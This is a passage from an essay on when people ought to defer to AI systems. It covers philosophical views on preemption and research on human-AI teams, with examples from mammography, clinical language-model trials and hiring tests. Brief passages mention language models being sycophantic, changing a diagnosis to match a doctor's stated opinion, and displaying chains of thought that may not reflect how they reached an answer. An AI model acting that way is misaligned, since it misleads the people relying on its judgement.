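Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption with a different argument. Suppose Sara, a pupil, learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests he was wrong, but Einstein had that kind of experience too and was much better at judging what it showed about physics. If Sara counts her experience again, her confidence will differ slightly from his, and the difference will most likely be a mistake. She should therefore set her experience aside, much as someone who learns that a red lamp is lighting a room should stop relying on how red the objects in it look.

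According to Grundmann, this holds only if Sara has no reason to think any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert's judgement rests on something outside the expert's field.
- The same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer.

He thinks a layperson facing an expert will typically meet these requirements, since experts usually know everything relevant that the layperson knows.

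A doctor using the screening program often won't meet the first condition, because the program has only the scan, while she may have felt a lump, read the patient's notes or learned that the patient has a metal implant. Grundmann's argument may give her reason to set aside her own opinion about a shadow on the scan, but not to ignore the lump. Even for the shadow, the argument is weaker than for Sara's experience. Sara can assume that Einstein thought about simultaneity as she does and found a flaw, whereas the doctor doesn't know whether the program's calculation took account of the feature that worries her.

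#### Absurd answers

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves the patient with no way to reject this advice, because the doctor's judgement has replaced all her own reasons. Grundmann replies that it replaces only her reasons within the doctor's field. She can still reject the advice because she has never heard of anyone taking so many pills, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. He accepts that it could be rational for her to believe the doctor if she lived in an isolated community and had no such information.

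He is willing to accept this because true statements can also sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the player's chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but about 85% of people don't switch. If people could reject any expert claim that sounds false, they would also reject the correct advice to switch.

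That seems right for the puzzle but too strong for the pills. Even in an isolated community, people know that doctors misspeak, and a slip of the tongue is a much more likely explanation than a real need for more than one pill a second. An absurd answer from a chatbot deserves at least as much suspicion, since chatbots are known to make things up. For the screening program, the hospital can collect the answers that its doctors considered absurd and count how many turned out to be right, so nobody has to rely on intuition.

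### Why AI may make preemption worse

Lange discusses three objections to preemption and argues that each is more serious when the authority is an AI system.

One danger of deferring to a system is that users may do so uncritically. A layperson may have noticed something that an authority missed, but Lange thinks that a system's success encourages users to assume it has already allowed for whatever they know. For example, a doctor might ignore a patient's implant because she supposes that such a good program must have taken it into account. This danger is serious, but the doctor's mistake is about what information the program had. The hospital can reduce the danger by telling its doctors exactly what information the program receives and which kinds of patient it was tested on.

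Another objection is that preemption can trap people in bad communities. In Lackey's example, a trusted pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces their own moral reasons, they can't use those reasons to see that he is wrong. Grundmann answers that they can usually rely on the disagreement of other moral authorities, but admits that this fails if the community is cut off from them. Lange argues that AI can cut people off less visibly, by determining what they see, and that AI systems give few signs, such as hesitation, that they are failing.

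How far this applies depends on the system. The screening program has no influence over which medical journals doctors read, but a chatbot may supply both an answer and the articles a user reads to check it. A user who relies on it for both is much like Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against its own readings. That user needs to find some evidence without the chatbot's help.

The last objection is that a person who defers to an AI system may not understand why its answer is right. Someone who defers to a human expert can often learn the expert's reasons, but many AI systems give only an output. A doctor who adopts the program's diagnosis over her own may be more likely to be right but unable to explain the diagnosis to her patient. Grundmann's partial answer is that people still have the reasons that the expert's opinion replaced, so a learner can first believe the expert and then practise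 reasoning her own way to the same answer. Trainee doctors could use the program this way, but they would also need later test results to avoid learning its mistakes about patients with scars.

### Lange's rule

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which a system's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a weighty one. He turns this into a rule. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of these situations:

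- The question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer.

This is very close to preemption with defeaters. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that learning an authority's opinion gives a layperson reason to think it results from a better evaluation of her evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. Their argument does not cover evidence the authority lacked. A preemptionist can also stop treating a source as an authority if it gives opinions outside its field or keeps making mistakes, and can take account of other authorities who disagree. If none of Lange's four situations applies, his user defers too,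 so a doctor who has only the scan would give the same answer under either rule.

The total-evidence view itself, unlike the rule, does imply something different, because it counts the doctor's own reading in every case. It can therefore explain why she is less confident when she disagrees with the program. A preemptionist may be able to accept this too. Grundmann says that if a thousand laypeople, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, independently agree on a calculation, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. (For a yes/no question, agreement among 55 people who are each right 51% of the time would be enough.) If other people's verdicts count, it is hard to see why the doctor's own shouldn't, treated simply as the verdict of someone who is right 90% of the time.

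The rule's vaguest term is "comparably reliable". If a doctor who is right 90% of the time is comparable to a program that is right 95% of the time, every disagreement gives her a reason not to defer, and the rule never requires her to accept an answer she thinks is wrong. If she isn't comparable, her disagreement doesn't count as a reason of this kind. Calculating how likely each of them is to be right when they disagree avoids this problem because it needs no threshold.

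#### Can users tell when to withhold deference?

Disagreement is easy to see, but the other situations are harder to recognise. A doctor can tell that a patient with a metal implant falls outside the program's tested range only if the hospital has told her that no test patient had one. Recurring errors are hard for one person to detect. If she sees two patients a week with scars, the program will misread about six of their scans in ten weeks, and she will learn of only the mistakes that later tests reveal. A hospital that pools results from 50 such doctors could find the pattern in a week or two, once the test results came in.

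The hardest thing to judge is whether the program missed something. Grundmann cites psychological research suggesting that people who lack competence in a subject often don't notice, and so tend to be too confident when they disagree with others. The doctors who most often think they have spotted the program's mistake may therefore be the ones who should overrule it least. Suppose one of them reverses 60 answers in a year and is right about 24. She has corrected 24 answers and made 36 wrong, a net loss of 12 correct answers, though she may clearly remember the 24. Experiments on overruling can show how common this is, but a hospital that records every reversal can also find out which of its doctors improve on the program, and for which patients.

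Lange suggests that users can sometimes give the system the evidence it lacked and ask again. This is possible with a chatbot, but Bell mentions that language models can be sycophantic. If a chatbot changes its diagnosis after a doctor says she disagrees, it may simply be following her opinion. She should give it the new fact without saying what she thinks the fact shows.

Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the requirements for authority, which include continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer. He thinks narrow medical imaging programs can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical tests and doctors have a way to question odd results.

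### Losing the skill to disagree

Lange also warns that specialists who always defer may lose the ability to notice when a system is wrong. He thinks his view reduces this risk because it requires doctors to keep looking for reasons not to defer.

This is a reason to be careful about a policy of deference, but it doesn't make the program's answer about today's patient less likely to be true. Grundmann makes a similar distinction about the philosophers Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams. If one had been slightly more reliable and the other had always deferred, their debates would have ended and philosophy would have been worse off. He thinks that might be a reason to keep arguing, but it wouldn't show that either was entitled to ignore the other's greater reliability.

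The long-run loss could still be large. Sending patients with scars to the doctors gains 22 correct answers per 1,000 scans if the doctors are right about 90% of those patients. If lack of practice lowered this to 80%, the gain would shrink to 12, and below 68% the hospital would do better to use the program for everyone. Doctors would also be less able to take over if the program broke down. If it is out of use 2% of the time, and regular practice keeps doctors at 90% accuracy instead of 75%, that practice gains the hospital about three correct answers per 1,000 scans.

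Doctors can stay in practice without deciding any cases. They can read a sample of scans before they see the program's answers, while the hospital uses the program's answers for the patients and later tells the doctors who was right. This takes staff time but loses no correct answers, whereas letting doctors decide a random tenth of cases would lose five per 1,000, more than the three it saves during breakdowns. If the sample includes plenty of patients with scars, the doctors will get most of their practice on the cases where the hospital still needs them.

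## What happens when people can overrule the system

A doctor who reverses some of the program's answers improves its results only if more than half of her reversals are right. Long before hospitals had AI programs, psychologists were collecting evidence on whether people can do this.

### Clinical judgement and statistical rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would get good grades. In clinical prediction, an expert looks at the information and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, someone puts the information into a fixed formula, which may just add up a few scores. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

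William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

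Meehl knew that a formula can leave out a decisive fact. Suppose a formula predicts a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then hear that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have influenced it. A patient with a metal implant poses the same problem for the screening program.

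People overrule formulas too often, for reasons much weaker than the professor's broken leg. His leg is a good reason because anyone can confirm that it is broken, and because it almost settles the question by itself. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed has neither advantage. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians tried to recognise progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula was right in 83% of new cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When the clinicians could also see the formula's answers, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%. Both groups improved, but they would have done better by copying the formula every time.

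Managers seem to overrule hiring tests too often. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), they report that managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good information that the test lacked, their hires should have stayed longer.

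### Aversion and over-trust

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered one explanation in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several experiments, the task was to predict how well business students had done, using details such as their test scores and work experience. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Others practised forecasting themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on their own. In the first experiment, most participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model's, while most who had seen them chose their own.

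Participants turned against the model even after seeing it forecast better than they did. They lost far more confidence in the model when it made errors than they lost in themselves when they made their own. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because participants also turned against the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

Losing confidence in a system after a single error can be sensible if the error exposes a cause that will produce more errors. But students' success is hard to predict, so any forecaster will often be wrong about it. The participants needed to compare the model's errors with their own, and many had just seen that the model was wrong no more often than they were.

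The same researchers found a partial remedy in 2018. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a couple of percentile points. Small adjustments can't do much harm, so participants who could make them made better forecasts than those who had to accept or reject the model outright.

People aren't always averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople adjusted their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference from studies that found aversion. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

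Doctors can also trust AI too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the rating was right, radiologists of all experience levels rated the mammogram correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or weak designs. An experiment with planted errors also can't show how much harm a real system would do, since that depends on how often the system is wrong.

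Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays. The AI model was better than 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. The team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the model's output too little weight.

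The findings that people trust programs too much and that they trust them too little are compatible. Suppose a doctor follows the program in 60% of their disagreements, whoever is right. In those cases, she accepts 60% of its bad advice and rejects 40% of its good advice. An experiment on bad advice will show that she trusts the program too much, and one on good advice will show that she trusts it too little. Telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. To reduce both, she needs to get better at recognising which answers are wrong.

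### Displayed reasoning

Developers often hope that explanations will help with this. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and chatbots may show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing this text encourages users to defer for bad reasons. It resembles a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", but it may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Users who mistake the text for real deliberation, and already believe that AI is cleverer than people, have two reasons to defer, but neither helps them tell whether a particular answer is right.

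This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Lack and colleagues acknowledge that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to check it, but this doesn't show that displayed reasoning is why people rarely check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice and occasionally make them trust it more.

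Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. That seems too strong, because some reasons are useful even if they played no part in producing the answer. If a chatbot says a dose is too high because the patient's kidneys are failing, a doctor can look up the kidney results and judge the argument for herself. She can't do that if the chatbot says only that it has weighed all the symptoms carefully.

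### When a team beats both of its members

Hospitals often assume that a doctor and a program working together will do better than either alone. Researchers call this result complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for a set of cases D whose right answers are known. Let L_H be the loss when the person works alone, L_A the loss when the AI system works alone and L_T the loss when they work as a team. The team achieves complementarity on D if

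L_T(D) < min{L_H(D), L_A(D)}

The loss can be a simple count of errors, or it can weight worse errors more heavily. Over the hospital's 1,000 scans, the doctors make 100 errors and the program makes 50, so a team must make fewer than 50 to meet the definition. A team that made 60 would do much better than the doctors, but the hospital would do better still by using the program alone. Sending the patients with scars to the doctors and everyone else to the program leaves 28 errors, which meets the definition.

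Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared human-AI combinations with people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each of 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

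Part of that shortfall could be an artefact of the comparison. When people and an AI system are equally good, one of them will still score higher by luck, and the researchers compare the team with whichever scored higher. If each average came from 50 independent scores, this would make the team look about 0.08 standard deviations worse than it is. The effect would be smaller when one side is clearly better, so it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

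Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations lost accuracy on tasks that required a choice between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain on tasks such as writing or drawing (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, this gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

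Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People would have got the same 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest, so there is no sign that they knew when to overrule it. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. If the people's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would have been right about 95% of the time, so these participants chose between the two answers very well.

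Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and it implies that overruling becomes a weaker safeguard the more the system outperforms its users, because they will be less able to spot its mistakes.

### Newer studies, and the effect of feedback

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, similarly analysed 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether people improved the AI's results or made them worse.

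AI agents did nearly all the work for this review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent checked larger samples. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the second agent's agreement with the original results is limited reassurance. But the earlier review, which people carried out, reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

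People and AI did better together when they divided the work. The researchers did not assign which teams would do so, so the teams that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the policy of sending patients with scars to the doctors, who then don't have to judge, scan by scan, whether to trust the program.

Another way to avoid relying on that judgement is to collect the person's and the AI system's answers separately and combine them with a formula. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that teams regularly outperform both members when researchers do this. This is Meehl's comparison again, with an AI system's answer now among the pieces of information to combine. People often have something to add to that answer, but they are not very good at deciding how much weight to give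 each opinion.

Berger and colleagues think people might learn to do this if researchers gave them a chance. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

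The contrast between having and not having feedback was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses (g = −0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with apparent gains (g = 0.30, though the interval included zero). That makes sense, because a doctor can't learn which explanations accompany wrong answers unless she finds out which answers were wrong. But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Hospitals may also find feedback hard to provide, because missed cancers can take a year or more to be discovered.

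### A team's record as evidence

Suppose the hospital's doctors and program have often done better together than either did alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this record is evidence that the team is a reliable process, which helps justify a patient in believing the team's answer. They apply computational reliabilism to the whole team, including the rules by which the doctor consults the program, and treat this past complementarity as one of its reliability indicators. Complementarity suggests that the two are correcting each other's mistakes, because either would have made more errors alone.

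A doctor and a program are complementary if they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a perfect program would be perfectly reliable, but the two wouldn't be complementary, because the team couldn't make fewer errors than the program. And if a doctor is right 50% of the time, a program 55% and the team 60%, the team is complementary but nobody should rely on it.

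Whether a team is complementary matters much more to a hospital's managers than to its patients. Suppose two hospitals each have a team that is right 96% of the time. The first hospital's program is right 95% of the time on its own, and the second's is right 97% of the time. Only the first team is complementary, because the second does worse than its program alone. But patients have equally good reason to believe either team's answer, provided that the hospitals tested their teams equally well on similar patients. The managers of the second hospital, however, should change how it uses its program. For patients, complementarity is mainly useful as a sign that the team will keep catching errors when conditions change.

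It also can't guide a doctor's decision about the scan in front of her. Calculating it requires the right answers, and as Ferrario and colleagues observe, anyone who already had them wouldn't need a prediction. Like any track record, it may no longer hold after the program is updated, and it can hide a group for whom the team does badly. A team that makes 40 errors in 1,000 scans beats the program's 50, but if 20 of those errors are on patients with scars, and doctors alone make only ten on the same patients, those patients would have been better off with the doctors alone.

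Ferrario and colleagues add that hospitals should consider what resources the improvement takes. If a doctor spends ten extra minutes on each of 1,000 scans and the team makes two fewer errors than the program alone, each error avoided takes about 83 hours of her time.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with using an AI system to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. MASAI therefore tested triage combined with advice, not replacement, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

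*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Earlier reports had shown that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. The remaining question concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some of these are cancers that the earlier screening missed.

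There were 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they narrowly did. But they didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The headline claim in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore goes further than the trial's evidence.

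The trial's other encouraging result was a rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is less independent of the earlier findings than it looks, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, so most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, in which case earlier treatment might still help. Some might never have harmed the women. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer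 nor this kind of overdiagnosis.

Even so, the hospital's managers would have good reason to want this arrangement. It found more cancers with much less work, and 1.5% of healthy women in each group got a false alarm. The trial can't show complementarity, because it has no figures for the AI system alone. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the triage and how much from the marks on the scans.

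*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in 2026, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, but both differences could be due to chance. This trial comes closest to replacing radiologists, although they still discussed suspicious scans before recalling anyone. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, AI only advised a single radiologist, and cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review pools the three trials but advises against using the result, because the trials addressed different questions.

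### Language models advising clinicians

Trials of language models have mostly tested advice that doctors are free to ignore. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three 37% of the time, compared with 58% for doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77% for GPT-5 alone.

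The trial also recorded the doctors' answers before they saw the suggestions. In 178 answers, the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, and doctors corrected 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. These doctors rarely followed bad advice, but they also rejected about half of the good advice they needed. This doesn't show that GPT-5 should diagnose real patients by itself, since the written cases contained tidy information about a single disease.

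In a more discouraging 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In a separate trial on managing patients, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

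How doctors use a model's advice seems to affect their accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested two structured ways for doctors and a model to work together. Bentegeac and colleagues report that these raised accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, close to the 90% the model scored alone. They also cite a trial in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71% with a model's help and 43% without it. But Sánchez describes another trial in which a model's errors misled doctors who had received such training.

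All of these trials used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without a tool that automatically commented on their notes. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

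The officers with the tool kept better notes and wrote more appropriate treatment plans. The trial also suggests why the tool didn't achieve more. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious warning. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 195. The panel thought that 716 of the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Even if those 716 include all 82 cases with less sound advice and all 195 in which the officer followed it fully, officers wrongly ignored good advice or followed only part of it in at least 439 cases.

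A trial that lasts a few months can't show whether years of assistance make doctors worse at catching a system's errors. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can point out growths in the bowel during the examination. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began to use such a system routinely. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterward. Changes in their patients or workload may explain some of the fall.
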